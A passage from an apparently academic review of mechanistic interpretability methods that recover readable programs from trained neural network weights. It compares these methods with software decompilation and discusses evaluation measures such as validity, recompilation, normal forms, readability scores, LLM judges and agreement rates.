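To test how well reading weights works on ordinary trained networks, Goworek and colleagues trained networks to play three games that were not in the MIT study. In the first, the player is an asteroid falling towards a spaceship that shoots at it. The second is Whac-A-Mole, where moles pop up in nine holes and the player hits them by standing still. In the third, the player is confined to the middle row and shoots up and down at approaching targets. Astra was given each network's weights three times, without tools, and asked to identify the game.

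Astra recovered the layout of the board every time. An early Whac-A-Mole network had learned to use only six of the nine holes, and Astra found exactly those six, so it was clearly getting information from the weights. The layout is easy to recover, though, because training never changes the weights of an input that is never active, which stay at their small starting values. A plot of weight sizes in the input layer therefore roughly shows where objects appeared, and people can read it too.

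Astra mostly failed to identify how the games worked. It never identified the spaceship as the source of the hazards, and it called the asteroid game Frogger in all three runs. In Whac-A-Mole, it labeled the action that hits a mole as one the player avoids. It gave the correct answer for the last game, that the player was shooting, in only one of three runs, with 64% confidence.

Some of these misses matter less than others if the goal is a program that matches the network. Such a program has to choose the same moves, and it can do that without tracking who fired a bullet. The mistake about hitting moles matters more because it concerns what the network does and when. However, Astra was asked to describe a game, not to write Python that reproduced the trained players' moves. Its poor descriptions suggest that it would struggle to write such a program, but they don't prove it.

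Ahmed's image classifiers show a similar split between structure and meaning. Ahmed moved the four vehicle classes in a network trained on the well-known CIFAR-10 photographs to different output positions. Claude still worked out from the weights that those four outputs belonged together, but it named the outputs in the dataset's usual order, and every pair of classes it interpreted was wrong. A wrong class name would make a recovered classifier call an aeroplane a bird, whereas a Java decompiler can guess a variable name wrongly without changing the program's behaviour.

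Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani (2026) made the broadest comparison, in *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*. They gave Astra 1,461 problems that involved building, changing or analysing small networks. Astra could write analysis code but could run a network at most 50 times. It solved all 448 problems whose answers follow from the supplied weights and the task description alone. Of its 243 failures, 241 involved networks with trained weights.

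The messiness of trained weights may not explain all of this. In 228 of the 243 failures, the correct answer also depended on how a network behaves on real data, such as photographs, that Astra never received. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani also made their tasks harder step by step until Astra began to fail, so its overall success rate of 83% partly reflects where they stopped. None of the ten kinds of task was to write out a network as a program. But missing data would also be a problem for a decompiler working on a trained network, because the inputs that matter to that network are whatever its training data contained, whereas a compiled network comes with a statement of what its inputs can be.

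Attempts to write networks that look more like trained ones have made little progress. Lehmann found that random changes to the weights, no bigger than the first step of a standard training algorithm, removed most of a written network's success. When asked for sturdier weights, two of three language models produced networks that tolerated about 10,000 times more noise. But the training algorithm's first step on those networks was 10 to 100 times larger, and it still ruined most of them. Goworek and colleagues see a use for such networks if language models learn to write them well. Researchers could test their methods on a network with realistic weights and check the results against a written description of every unit, which no ordinary trained network has.

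## Syntactic correctness: whether the recovered code runs, and what that shows

Checking whether code runs doesn't require a source text, so this test works unchanged on trained networks. How much a pass shows depends on how the extraction method generates its code.

### Code that always runs

Some methods can't produce invalid code. Michaud and colleagues put the formulas they find into a Python template that already contains the loop and the return statement. When a task involves whole numbers, they may have to search for a formula by brute force, trying expressions of up to six symbols and checking each against 100 data points. If nothing fits within the computing limit, they insert the formula `a`, which returns a variable unchanged. They chose this fallback so that there would always be a program, even if its predictions were wrong. Huang and colleagues' direct translation of a transformer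 into RASP also always yields valid code.

Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Weights to Code*, build Python programs from parts. Their transformer has attention heads that only fetch a number from another position, and small modules that each combine two numbers. A search tool finds a formula for each module, and the method substitutes the formulas into one another until only the inputs remain. The resulting programs had an accuracy of 1.00 on 20 of 24 whole-number tasks. On binary division by three the accuracy was 0.67, and on a simulation of motion in a magnetic field it was 0.02. The magnetic program runs as smoothly as the others. (These scores compare the programs with the correct answers, so a low score could mean that the extraction failed or that the network never learned the task.)

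Valid code can also lose most of what a network has learned. In *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) trained transformers with the method of Friedman and colleagues, in which each component gradually moves from a mixture of options to a single one. Partway through training on addition, one network got 90.50% of its answers entirely right, but the program extracted at that point, with a single option for every component, got 14.16% right.

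### Code that may not run

A language model writes code one token at a time and can make mistakes that stop the code from running. The decompiler that Thurnherr and Riesen trained could also make such mistakes, and its output compiled 91% of the time. Checking whether the code runs can therefore catch errors from methods like these.

In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4 write Python functions that imitate single attention heads in four language models. Each function takes a text and predicts how strongly the head connects each token to the others. Their system gives a function a score of zero if its syntax is invalid or it doesn't run. Otherwise, the score is the overlap between the predicted attention pattern and the real one.

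Fewer than 4,000 candidates yielded one program for each of 1,664 heads. Checking that the code ran removed broken programs, but it couldn't show that a program described the right head. For 95.8% of the heads in GPT-2, a program written for another head fit better than the one written for the head itself.

Broken Python can also pass the check. Python normally raises an error for an undefined variable name only when it reaches the line that uses it, whereas Java's compiler rejects the program before it runs. If that line is in a branch for a rare kind of input, the Python program can run correctly thousands of times and then crash. Whether the program passes therefore depends partly on which inputs someone tried.

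### A valid program that explains nothing

Here is a Python program for any network with two hidden layers of ReLU units, meaning units that replace negative numbers with zero:

```python
import numpy as np
w = np.load("weights.npz")

def network(x):
    h1 = np.maximum(0, w["A1"] @ x + w["b1"])
    h2 = np.maximum(0, w["A2"] @ h1 + w["b2"])
    return w["A3"] @ h2 + w["b3"]
```

A recovered program could just load the network's weights from a file and multiply matrices. It would be valid code, and if it used the same arithmetic as the network, it would give exactly the same output for every input. It would therefore pass any test of behaviour, but reading it would not explain how the network solves its task. Validity and equivalence can't show that an extraction has succeeded unless there is also some limit on what the program may contain.

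Decompilers for C have a similar loophole. C compilers let programmers paste machine-level instructions into a program, a feature called inline assembly. A decompiler could copy all the original instructions into an empty function, and the result would recompile perfectly. *Echo* (Bi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a decompiler that discards any candidate containing inline assembly, because it is meant to recover readable code.

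A similar ban on stored weights would be hard to apply to networks, because some recovered programs are partly readable code and partly weights. The Python that Lee and colleagues extracted reads a table of learned weights from a file and uses it to choose the final answer. One of their programs is meant to list the distinct values in a sequence, starting with the most common. For the input 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, the correct answer is 4, 3, 1, but the program returned 4, 4, 1.

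The readable part had correctly counted four 4s. Without this count, the scores for the second place in the answer would have been 15.894 for 3 and 15.797 for 4. The count lowered the score for 3 by 8.584 but the score for 4 by only 1.445, so 4 ended with the higher score. Those two reductions come from the table of weights, and nothing in the readable code explains them.

### Which inputs the program covers

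A valid program may still not accept every input that the network accepts. This is the program that Michaud and colleagues recovered for binary addition, slightly tidied and with clearer names:

```python
def add(s, t):
    carry = 0
    digits = []
    for i in range(10):
        digits.append(carry ^ s[i] ^ t[i])
        carry = carry + s[i] + t[i] > 1
    return digits
```

The symbol `^` gives 1 if exactly one of two bits is 1. The rule inside the loop is the usual method of adding and carrying, which works for numbers of any length. But the loop always runs ten times. The program crashes on nine-digit numbers because there is no tenth digit to read, and it ignores the last two digits of twelve-digit numbers. The recurrent network has no such limit, since it repeats the same update for every digit.

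If a Java programmer writes a loop that runs ten times, the number 10 normally appears in the bytecode, and a decompiler can copy it from there. The 10 in the addition program comes instead from the benchmark, whose lists all have 10 or 20 items, and recompiling the program wouldn't reveal this problem.

Replacing `range(10)` with `range(len(s))` would remove the limit, but the program would then run on lengths at which nobody had compared it with the network. The programs of Zhang and colleagues already read the length from the input, so they too can run at untested lengths. Some of the programs of Huang and colleagues cover inputs that the network can't take. Their transformers have a maximum input length because they have a separate set of weights for each position, but a recovered program that uses only the frequencies of tokens, not their positions, could run on longer inputs.

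Whether a program recovered from a game-playing network is exactly right can depend on whether the input domain includes boards that could never occur in the game. Goworek and colleagues report that the programs recovered from Astra's Breakout network match it even on those impossible boards, because the network's decision units act as switches. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a Breakout network with much smaller weights in those units, and simple rules can reproduce that network exactly only on possible boards.

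### Recompiling to the same code

Software engineers also recompile recovered programs to check for strict equivalence, which means that the recovered program compiles to exactly the code the decompiler started from. This works because a compiler with fixed settings always turns the same source into the same code. A match makes tests unnecessary, which is especially useful for malware because nobody has to run it.

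Schulte, Ruchti and colleagues describe a tool called BED in *Evolving Byte-Equivalent Decompilation from "Big Code"*. BED searches for C code that compiles to exactly the same bytes as a target program. It assembles candidates from a database of human-written C code, compiles them, and compares the results with the target byte by byte. It then alters and recombines promising candidates and repeats the process. BED found an exact match for 10 of 19 small programs.

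A recovered program can match the original exactly even if its source code is different. One of the originals adds up even Fibonacci numbers, using variables called `pprev`, `prev`, `num` and `tot` and a named constant for the limit. BED's version compiles to identical bytes, although it calls the variables `x`, `y`, `sum1` and `sum2`, declares two of them with a different type, and writes the limit as a number.

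Echo, a decompiler built by Bi and colleagues, has a language model propose C code and the compiler settings that might have produced the target. Its search covers 29 compiler versions and 29 sets of options. Echo ignores differences in memory addresses between the compiled code and the target, and uses any other differences to repair the code. In one case, the model had written divisions by 3 and 5 where the original divided by 11 and 13. Wrong constants in the compiled instructions showed where to make the correction. On the Mirai malware, Echo exactly matched 22 of 62 functions.

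The other 40 functions may still be correct, because recompiled code sometimes differed from the target only in the processor registers it used to hold a value, which doesn't affect the result.

### Why trained networks lack this return trip

To apply the same method to a trained network, a researcher would need a tool that turns a correct recovered program back into that network's weights.

Tracr's weights look nothing like trained ones, so even a perfect program would compile to weights different from the network's. Language models can also write weights for a given strategy, but their results vary from run to run. Astra's Breakout networks, for example, had different scores. The program that loads its weights from a file would pass easily, because those are the original weights.

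Another idea is to label training examples with the recovered program and train a new network on them. Training usually starts from random weights, so the new network would almost certainly end up with different weights from the original, even if the program were exactly right. Huang and colleagues found that a different random start can even produce a different recovered program, though the programs were often similar.

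Suppose a researcher retrains the network on labels from the recovered program, using the original random starting weights and the same examples in the same order. If every label matches the original, training will reproduce the original weights, assuming the hardware does its arithmetic the same way each time. But a list of the training answers would also pass this test, because training uses only the program's answers to the training examples, whereas a compiler translates the whole program.

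Even with a real compiler, comparing weights would be difficult, because ReLU networks, like the recurrent networks described earlier, can compute the same function with many different weights. Take a network with one input and two ReLU units:

N(x) = 2 · max(0, x − 1) + 3 · max(0, 4 − x)

Each unit has an input weight, a constant and an output weight. Swapping the units changes only the order of the sum. Scaling works because, for any positive number c,

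(a/c) · max(0, c(wx + b)) = a · max(0, wx + b).

Multiplying a unit's input weight and constant by c therefore has no effect if the output weight is divided by c. The table shows three versions of the network.

| Version | First unit | Second unit | N(3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1, −1, 2 | −1, 4, 3 | 4 + 3 = 7 |
| Units swapped | −1, 4, 3 | 1, −1, 2 | 3 + 4 = 7 |
| Swapped, then second unit scaled by 10 | −1, 4, 3 | 10, −10, 0.2 | 3 + 4 = 7 |

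The first and last versions differ in all six positions but give the same output for every x. Swapping units works in many kinds of network, while scaling depends on ReLU or a similar activation function, as *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) explains. The units in a 32-unit layer can be ordered in about 2.6 × 10³⁵ ways, and scaling gives infinitely many versions of each ordering.

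### Whether normal forms would help

Java comparisons ignore the order of the constant pool, and a comparison of networks could similarly ignore the order and scale of units by first putting both networks into a normal form, a standard version chosen from all those that compute the same function. For the two-unit network, one could scale each unit until its input weight is 1 or −1, then list the units by input weight. All three versions in the table become −1, 4, 3 followed by 1, −1, 2.

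This simple rule misses some equivalent networks. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks*, gives this pair, where σ(z) means max(0, z):

f₁ = σ(x₁ + x₂ − 2) + σ(−x₁ − 1) + σ(−x₂ − 1) − 6
f₂ = σ(−x₁ − x₂ + 2) + σ(x₁ + 1) + σ(x₂ + 1) − 10

No swapping or positive scaling turns one into the other, because every unit's input has the opposite sign. But σ(z) − σ(−z) = z, so subtracting the three units of f₂ from those of f₁ leaves

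(x₁ + x₂ − 2) + (−x₁ − 1) + (−x₂ − 1) = −4,

and the constants −6 and −10 make up the difference. The functions are equal everywhere. Ramakrishnan proves that, for networks with one hidden layer, this identity is the only source of symmetries beyond the more obvious ones, and provides a program that computes a "minimal form". Deeper networks are harder.

Michaud and colleagues use normal forms to make recurrent networks readable. For a network that adds the last five numbers in a list, the program recovered without this step is full of arbitrary constants such as 198 and 483. With this step, the program stores the last five numbers and adds them.

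However, their main normal form, the Jordan form, is unstable. Suppose part of a network's update is the matrix

[0 1; δ 0],

with the semicolon separating its rows. If δ is exactly 0, the matrix is already in Jordan form. If δ is 0.0001, its Jordan form is [0.01 0; 0 −0.01], and the 1 has disappeared. Trained weights are never exact, so two networks that behave almost identically can have very different normal forms. The researchers deal with this by treating small values as zero, and they also round weights that are within 0.01 of a whole number. That makes the program simpler, but the rounded network may no longer compute quite the same function.

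A compiled program might also have a different number of units or layers from the trained network. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) points out that networks of different shapes can compute the same function. However, a normal form for networks of a single shape can't match such networks to each other.

Even with a perfect normal form, researchers could only compare one network with another, so they would first need to compile the program into a network. The comparison would also be too strict when only the highest-scoring token counts as the answer. For example, a trained network might give the right token a score of 7 where the compiled program gives it 10. The two could choose the same token on every input and still compute different functions, so comparing their normal forms would reject a correct program.

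## Syntactic distortion when there is no original text

Researchers can't check a program recovered from a trained network by recompiling it, and they can't measure its syntactic distortion either.

### Why the score is undefined

The argument has three steps:

1. Syntactic distortion is the number of edits between the original program's syntax tree and the recovered program's, divided by the size of the original tree.
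2. The original tree comes from parsing the source text.
3. A trained network has no source text.

When there is no original text, there are no edits to count and no size to divide by, so syntactic distortion is undefined.

The first two steps are definitions, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to find a source text. The training script is one text that a person wrote, but it can't describe what a particular network does, because the same script can train one network to sort and another to count, depending on the data.

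A better candidate is the code that produced the correct answers for the training examples. It existed before the network and performs the same task, but training uses only its answers. If a researcher replaced one sorting method in that code with another, the training data would stay the same, and so could the trained network. The program recovered from the network would then have two distortion scores, one for each version of the code, and the difference between them would come from code that had no effect on the network.

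### Comparing with a textbook algorithm

Using a standard algorithm for the task in place of the missing original always produces a number, but that number measures how closely the recovered program matches what people expected to find.

Huang and colleagues trained several networks to count. Given 12 and 16, a network should write 12, 13, 14, 15, 16. One network got every answer right at the lengths it had trained on, up to 50 tokens, but only 24% at lengths of 51 to 100 and none at 101 to 150. A decompiler that ignored the weights and always returned a textbook counting loop would have zero distortion. But the loop counts correctly at every length, so it would disagree with this network on every input in the longest range.

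The repair can also penalize a good description. The program that Huang and colleagues recovered from a sorting network first writes the smallest number in the list. It then repeatedly writes the smallest number larger than the last one it wrote, and stops when there isn't one. For the list 10, 15, 4, 9, it writes 4, then 9, 10 and 15. This is close to selection sort but far from quicksort and merge sort, which are equally standard methods, so the score would depend on which method the researcher chose for comparison.

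Comparing a recovered program with a known algorithm can still help test a theory about what networks learn. Earlier researchers had predicted that a transformer would copy a list with no repeated tokens by finding where the current token appeared earlier and writing the token that followed it. The program Huang and colleagues recovered does exactly this, but this match supports the prediction only if there is separate evidence that the program describes the network.

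### Binaries have no unique source either

A defender of distortion might reply that ordinary decompilers have the same problem. *Towards Scalable Evaluation of Software Understanding* (Magin, Wache and colleagues, 2025) points out that many source texts can produce the same compiled program, so a decompiler's "correct" output is undefined. For example, two different C programs that add up Fibonacci numbers compiled to identical bytes.

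This is a fair criticism of distortion as a measure of correctness, since a Java decompiler can lose points for failing to guess a choice that the compiler erased. But the score is still well defined. A programmer wrote one of the texts that could have produced the bytecode before anyone ran the decompiler, so the grader can't pick a different text to get a better result. The score also has a practical meaning, because it measures how far the output is from code that a person found natural to write.

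An analyst studying malware has no source text either, but can at least choose a decompiler that did well on similar programs. The nearest equivalent for networks is to test the recovery method on compiled networks, but these may differ too much from trained networks for the results to apply to them.

Since no single correct program is privileged, any of them could count as the original. Distortion would then be the distance from the recovered program to the nearest program that behaves like the network. Every correct program would get a perfect score, however unreadable, because its distance to itself is zero. Scoring an incorrect program would require knowing which programs are correct, which is what the tester wanted to find out.

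### Two texts for the sum of five numbers

Two correct programs can have very different texts. Michaud and colleagues recovered two programs for adding up the last five numbers in a list, one plain and one full of constants.

Each program keeps five variables, a to e, and updates them all at once when it reads a new number x. The plain program starts with all five at 0, while the other starts with 198, −11, −3, 483 and 0. In the last column of the table, p, q, r, s and t are the five most recent inputs, from newest to oldest.

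| Variable | Plain update | Update with constants | What the second program is storing |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | x | −b + c + 190 | 198 − q − r |
| b | a | b − c − d − e + x + 480 | p + 2q + r + s + t − 11 |
| c | b | b − e + 8 | q + r + s + t − 3 |
| d | c | −b + e − x + 472 | 483 − (p + q + r + s + t) |
| e | d | a + b − e − 187 | q + t |
| Output | a + b + c + d + e | −d + 483 | p + q + r + s + t |

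The last column takes some algebra to find but is easy to check. Before any input arrives, p to t are all zero, and the formulas give the starting values 198, −11, −3, 483 and 0. Each update then preserves the pattern. For d, a new number x gives

−(p + 2q + r + s + t − 11) + (q + t) − x + 472 = 483 − (x + p + q + r + s).

x has replaced the oldest input, t. The other four rows work the same way, so the two programs give identical outputs for every list of whole numbers they accept.

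The two programs have little text in common beyond the loop. The second has 16 additions and subtractions where the plain one has four, and almost every expression would need editing to turn one into the other. The score would also depend on which program counted as the original, because the two trees have different sizes, and neither program is the original. Most people would prefer the plain program for its readability, since the two behave identically.

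Michaud and colleagues also had to choose among equivalent texts when a network's memory consisted of bits. For binary addition, the hidden states form four clusters, but nothing in the network labels them 00, 01, 10 and 11. Their method tries all 24 ways of assigning the labels and keeps the one that gives the shortest program. The recovered text therefore depends on both the network and a preference for short programs.

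### Rewriting a transformer exactly

Huang and colleagues developed the most complete method so far for extracting a program from an ordinarily trained transformer. They begin with a translation that loses nothing under one assumption.

The assumption concerns layer normalization, a step that keeps the numbers inside a transformer at a similar scale. At each position, it takes the list of numbers x, subtracts their average x̄, and divides by a measure of their spread. It then multiplies by learned weights γ and adds learned constants β. The division causes trouble because the spread depends on the input. The researchers replace it with multiplication by fixed weights γ′:

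(x − x̄) / √(σ²(x) + ε) · γ + β → (x − x̄) · γ′ + β

Here σ²(x) is the variance of the numbers, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The researchers prove that, if this replacement changes nothing, a GPT-2-type transformer is exactly equivalent to a program in their dialect of RASP, and that this program can be written directly from the weights.

The proof works by keeping different kinds of information apart. A transformer starts by adding two lists of numbers at each position, one for the token and one for the position. Call them E·token and P·pos, where E and P are weight matrices. An attention head scores how relevant position j is to position i by multiplying the two sums together:

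(E·tokenᵢ + P·posᵢ)ᵀ QᵀK (E·tokenⱼ + P·posⱼ)

Q and K are the head's weights. Multiplying out the brackets gives four terms, which pair token with token, token with position, position with token, and position with position. Each term becomes a separate `select` line. The token-with-token line contains the matrix EᵀQᵀKE, which has one row and one column for each token. A reader can look up how strongly "b" attends to "a" in this matrix, but not in Q or K, because their rows and columns don't correspond to tokens.

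The drawback is length, because the program needs a separate variable for every route that information can take through the network. Huang and colleagues trained two transformers to find the most frequent character in a string, one with a single layer and one with four, and with four attention heads in each layer. The program starts with two variables, and every layer multiplies that number by ten. The last layer of the larger network therefore has 2,000 variables to pair up, which takes 4 million `select` lines for each of the four heads. The full program has 56 lines for the one-layer network and 16,201,616 for the four-layer network.

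The researchers calculated these figures with a formula and never wrote out the longer program. The formula assumes that they split each feed-forward step into one piece per input, which is an approximation. Exact translations, without the split, would be 38 and 331,700 lines long by the same formula.

### Pruning and naming

The next stage removes whatever the network doesn't need. Huang and colleagues use causal interventions, replacing a value inside the network with a constant that carries no information about the input and checking whether the output changes. They learn constants that do as little damage as possible. Each connection has an adjustable gate, and training balances staying close to the network's original outputs against closing as many gates as possible. To avoid handling millions of lines, they first prune connections between whole components, then individual routes through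 those that remain, and finally the separate terms of the attention scores.

Both programs for the most frequent character shrink to three lines. Leaving out the treatment of special tokens, they are:

```
a1 = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
logits1 = project(inp=a1, op=(inp==out))
prediction = softmax(logits1)
```

The empty brackets mean that every position gets equal attention, so `a1` holds each character's share of the string. For "obro", the shares are a half for o and a quarter each for b and r. The second line uses these shares directly as scores for the possible answers, and the third turns the scores into probabilities, so o gets the highest probability.

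In the last stage, the researchers replace learned parts with named ones from a small library. For example, `inp==out` stands for a matrix that passes each token's value straight to the same token in the output, and `k==q-1` stands for attention to the previous position. Feed-forward steps have their own names, including one for an operation that keeps only the largest value. If nothing in the library fits, the researchers simplify a matrix by rounding it and removing small values, or show a person what a feed-forward step does to sample inputs.

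### Which networks gave short programs

Huang and colleagues counted a decompilation as successful if the program agreed with the network on at least 90% of test inputs. The program agreed on an input only if it made the same prediction as the network at every position that mattered for the task. They chose the shortest program that passed.

The networks were trained on inputs of length up to 50 and tested on lengths up to 150. For each of eight algorithmic tasks, at least one network still worked on the longer inputs, and the method succeeded on all eight. It failed on the three tasks where no network worked on the longer inputs: copying strings with repeated symbols, binary addition, and deciding whether a string has an even number of ones.

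The researchers also used 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by a rule, such as correctly nested brackets. Each network had to list which symbols could come next. Fourteen networks handled longer strings, and the method succeeded on nine of them. The other five had perfect scores at every length tested, so good performance doesn't guarantee a readable program. In all five, replacing layer normalization with fixed weights changed the network's behavior too much. The method also failed on the three networks that couldn't handle longer strings.

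Some of the failures on weaker networks may have come from requiring the program to match their erratic behavior on long inputs. Huang and colleagues tested this on six networks that were almost perfect up to length 50 and poor at the longest lengths. When they compared each program with its network only up to length 50, the method worked for three of the networks. For the other three, agreement stayed near zero, so even their correct answers seem to come from something this method can't simplify.

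As Huang and colleagues say in their slides, the approach is unlikely to turn a whole language model into a short program, but it might recover short programs for parts of one.

The exact translation is a poor substitute for the missing original text, even though it comes directly from the weights and requires no guessing, because measuring distortion against it would reverse the ranking. The translation itself would score zero, while the three-line program would score close to 100 edits per 100 nodes because almost all of the translation has been removed. The purpose of the later stages is to move as far from the translation as the network's behavior allows.

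### Program length and agreement

Researchers therefore need some other way to compare recovered programs. Huang and colleagues mainly use length and agreement together, because an empty program would win on length alone and the 16-million-line translation would win on agreement alone. They vary how strongly they reward closed gates to get a range of programs, then see how much agreement falls as the programs get shorter.

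Counting lines works without a source text, but lines are a poor unit of length. The sorting program has only five lines. One contains a matrix with a row and column for each of 150 numbers, which makes more than 22,500 entries, and another contains a feed-forward step that matched nothing in the library. A fairer count would include the contents of the matrices, and a regular pattern would then add less to the length than an irregular one.

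The program's length also depends on the language. `k==q-1` is short because someone put it in the library. The method picks the shortest program that agrees with the network on at least nine inputs in ten, so it favors programs that omit behavior that rarely affects the answer.

### The share of named parts

Another possible measure is how much of the program consists of named operations. In the published programs, names replace 34% of `select` operations, 30% of `project` operations and 19% of feed-forward steps. Most of the program text is therefore still learned numbers or functions, which a reader has to interpret from charts.

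A higher share of named matrices makes a program easier to read but can make it less accurate. The researchers accept a named matrix as long as agreement stays above 95% of its level after pruning. Average agreement was 95% both before and after naming. But agreement fell from 92% to 80% for a program that finds the more common bit in each of three interleaved strings, and from 94% to 86% for one of the counting programs. Both fell below the 90% that the researchers required for success. Each of these two tasks has another published program, from a different network, that stays at or above 90%.

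The share also depends on which patterns the library's writers chose to name. Adding a name for a common pattern would raise the share without changing any network or what its program computes.

### Similarity across training runs

If there is no original program, we can at least compare recovered programs with each other. Huang and colleagues trained ten networks on each of the eight tasks, changing only the random start.

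| Task | Networks decompiled, of 10 | Different programs |
|---|---|---|
| Most frequent character | 10 | 1 |
| Most frequent bit | 10 | 1 |
| Sorting | 10 | 2 |
| Reversing a list without repeats | 9 | 4 |
| Copying a list without repeats | 7 | 3 |
| Copying a list without repeated pairs | 7 | 4 |
| Most frequent bit in three interleaved strings | 2 | 2 |
| Counting | 1 | 1 |

The most impressive result is in the first row, where the ten networks still had seven different patterns of connections after pruning but all gave the same program. A program doesn't record which head or layer does a job, so it can reveal similarities between networks that are wired differently. The programs were also fairly stable when the researchers pruned the same network with different settings. For 10 of 21 networks, every run that passed the 90% bar gave the same program.

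Similarity across runs is evidence that the result doesn't depend on one particular random start. It can't show that the result is correct, because a decompiler that always printed the same textbook algorithm would get a perfect similarity score.

The method can also recover different programs from two checkpoints of the same network without making a mistake. The researchers studied a network that copies lists without repeated pairs. The program they recovered from it treats each run of three tokens as a single item, and agreed with the network on 91% of inputs. The program they recovered from a checkpoint saved earlier in training skips this step and relies on attention alone, and agreed with that checkpoint on 99% of inputs. The network quite possibly changed its way of copying during training, and if it did, recovering the same program from both checkpoints would have been a mistake.

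### Readability scores that need no source

Software engineers who work without source code have tried to score readability directly. *R2I* (Eom, Kim and colleagues, 2024) describes a score between 0 and 1 based on 31 features of the recovered code. Most are counts from the code's syntax tree, such as the numbers of variables, operators and `goto` commands, which make a program jump to another line. A survey of 22 people helped to set the features' weights.

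The score is relative, so it needs at least two versions of the same code. For a feature where less is better, each version gets

e^(−log₁₀(1 + Δ)),

where Δ is how far its count exceeds the lowest count in the group. Take the two programs for the sum of five numbers, and count only additions and subtractions. The plain program has the fewest, so Δ is 0 and it gets 1. The other has 12 more and gets about 0.33. The full score is a weighted average over all the features on which the versions differ.

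The scores seem to match people's preferences reasonably well. Among six decompilers for C programs, Hex-Rays had the highest average score, 0.604, and 58.3% of survey responses chose its code as the most readable. Radare2 had the lowest, 0.448, and most often came last in the survey.

This kind of score could rank several programs recovered from one network, but Eom and colleagues tested it only on C-like code, and it would need new features for Python or RASP. They also deliberately leave accuracy out of the score, which is a more serious limitation. Deleting the code that handles a rare case would probably raise a program's score.

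Magin and colleagues give the extreme example of a "decompiler" that outputs a "hello world" program whatever the input program does. Its output is short, simple and easy to read, and it compiles. They also describe a subtler way to cheat, which is to rename `param1` as `server_address` when it isn't a server address. This makes the code look more informative but misleads the reader.

### Scores from language models

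A language model can judge qualities that are hard to count, such as whether a variable's name suits its use. *DecompileBench* uses a model to compare pairs of decompiled C functions on 12 criteria, then ranks the decompilers with a chess-style rating system. The model's judgments agreed fairly well with those of human experts (a kappa of 0.778, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give). The model rated the output of language-model decompilers as easier to understand than that of the leading commercial tools, even though the language-model decompilers' functional correctness was 52.2% lower.

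In *CODEFUSE-DEBENCH*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) found a similar conflict when they changed the compiler settings. With the most aggressive optimization, the decompiled code had the lowest readability scores but behaved correctly most often.

One example is a short C function that takes five integers, a to e, checks them in order, and returns the position of the first one that isn't greater than zero. The decompiler Angr recovered a chain of conditions that is easier to follow than the original. Ghidra's version has an extra variable, a condition that also changes a value, and the odd-looking line `return (0 < e) + 4`.

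Ghidra's version is correct. The odd line adds 1 to 4 if e is positive and 0 if it isn't, so it returns 5 or 4, as it should. Angr's version is wrong in a way that can't be seen from the layout of the code. It declares all five inputs as unsigned, a type that can't hold negative numbers, so the computer reads −1 as 4,294,967,295, which is greater than zero, and the check passes when it should fail.

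The language model in this study gave Angr a low score for its types only because it had the original source, which declares the inputs as ordinary signed integers. The judge in *DecompileBench* also sees the source function and treats it as the correct answer. A judge of a program recovered from a trained network would have no such text. It could still comment on style, but it would lack the information that exposed Angr's mistake. Running both versions on a negative number would expose the mistake without any source, and a network can be compared with its recovered program in the same way.

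### Testing what a reader can work out

Magin and colleagues propose measuring how well a person or a language model understands decompiled code by asking them to pick the right description of it from several choices. In their main example, the original function returns an object's length. One decompiler gives `return *(param1 + 8)` and a better one gives `return self._length`. The reader must choose among the names `getLength`, `getArea`, `getWidth` and `setLength`. If readers choose correctly more often with the second version, the second decompiler has helped them. Comparing two versions also stops a researcher from getting a good result just by asking easy questions.

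The correct answer in this example is the function's original name, which again comes from the source. But questions about behavior need no source when researchers can find the answers by running the network. They could give readers a recovered program and ask what the network will return for a certain input, or which change to the input would alter its answer. To test whether names help, they could show some readers the program before names are added and others the program with names.

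This test, unlike a readability score, would penalize a clean program that is wrong, because readers who trusted it would give wrong answers. It would also penalize an accurate program that nobody can follow. Readers would have to answer without running the code, though. Otherwise, someone given a program that just loads the network's weights could answer every question correctly without learning anything about how the network works.

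## Agreement on tested inputs

A tester can run a network and a recovered program on the same inputs and count how often their outputs match. This is semantic equivalence modulo inputs, with the network in place of the original program. In the Java study, each class either passed or failed its tests, but comparisons with networks usually give a percentage, which can change drastically depending on how the tester sets up the comparison.

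### The agreement rate

Let P be the program and N the network. Their agreement rate is

A = Pr[ R(P(x), N(x)) ], for x drawn at random from D.

D is the input domain together with the probability of each input, and R is the condition that two outputs must meet to count as the same. In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) study attackers who copy a company's model by sending it queries. They use an equivalent formula and call the result fidelity. A copy that computes exactly the same function has a fidelity of 1 for any D and R, but a lower figure is hard to interpret without knowing both.

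In one task from the benchmark of Michaud and colleagues, a network reads a string of brackets and, after each bracket, outputs 1 if the string so far is balanced and 0 otherwise. Suppose the network never makes a mistake, and a useless "recovered program" always outputs 0.

| Inputs | What counts as a match | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| Random strings of ten brackets | Same output at one position | 94.5% |
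| Random strings of ten brackets | Same output at all ten positions | 62.3% |
| Balanced strings of ten brackets | Same output at all ten positions | 0% |

The program reaches 94.5% because balanced strings are rare. No string of odd length is balanced, and only 42 of the 1,024 possible strings of ten brackets are. The program fails on every balanced string because the network outputs 1 at the last bracket.

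Huang and colleagues treat an input as matched only if the program agrees with the network at every position that counts, and a program passes if it matches on at least 90% of inputs. This is stricter than requiring agreement at 90% of positions. If a program had an independent 1% chance of differing from the network at each of 50 positions, it would match on only 61% of inputs. To match on 90%, it would have to agree with the network at about 99.8% of positions.

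Comparing top answers ignores how confident the network is. Suppose a network gives two possible tokens probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49. A program that gives them 0.99 and 0.01 has the same top answer, and a program that gives them 0.49 and 0.51 doesn't, although its probabilities are almost identical to the network's. A common measure of the difference between probabilities is the KL divergence,

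KL = Σ p_N(y) · ln( p_N(y) / p_P(y) ),

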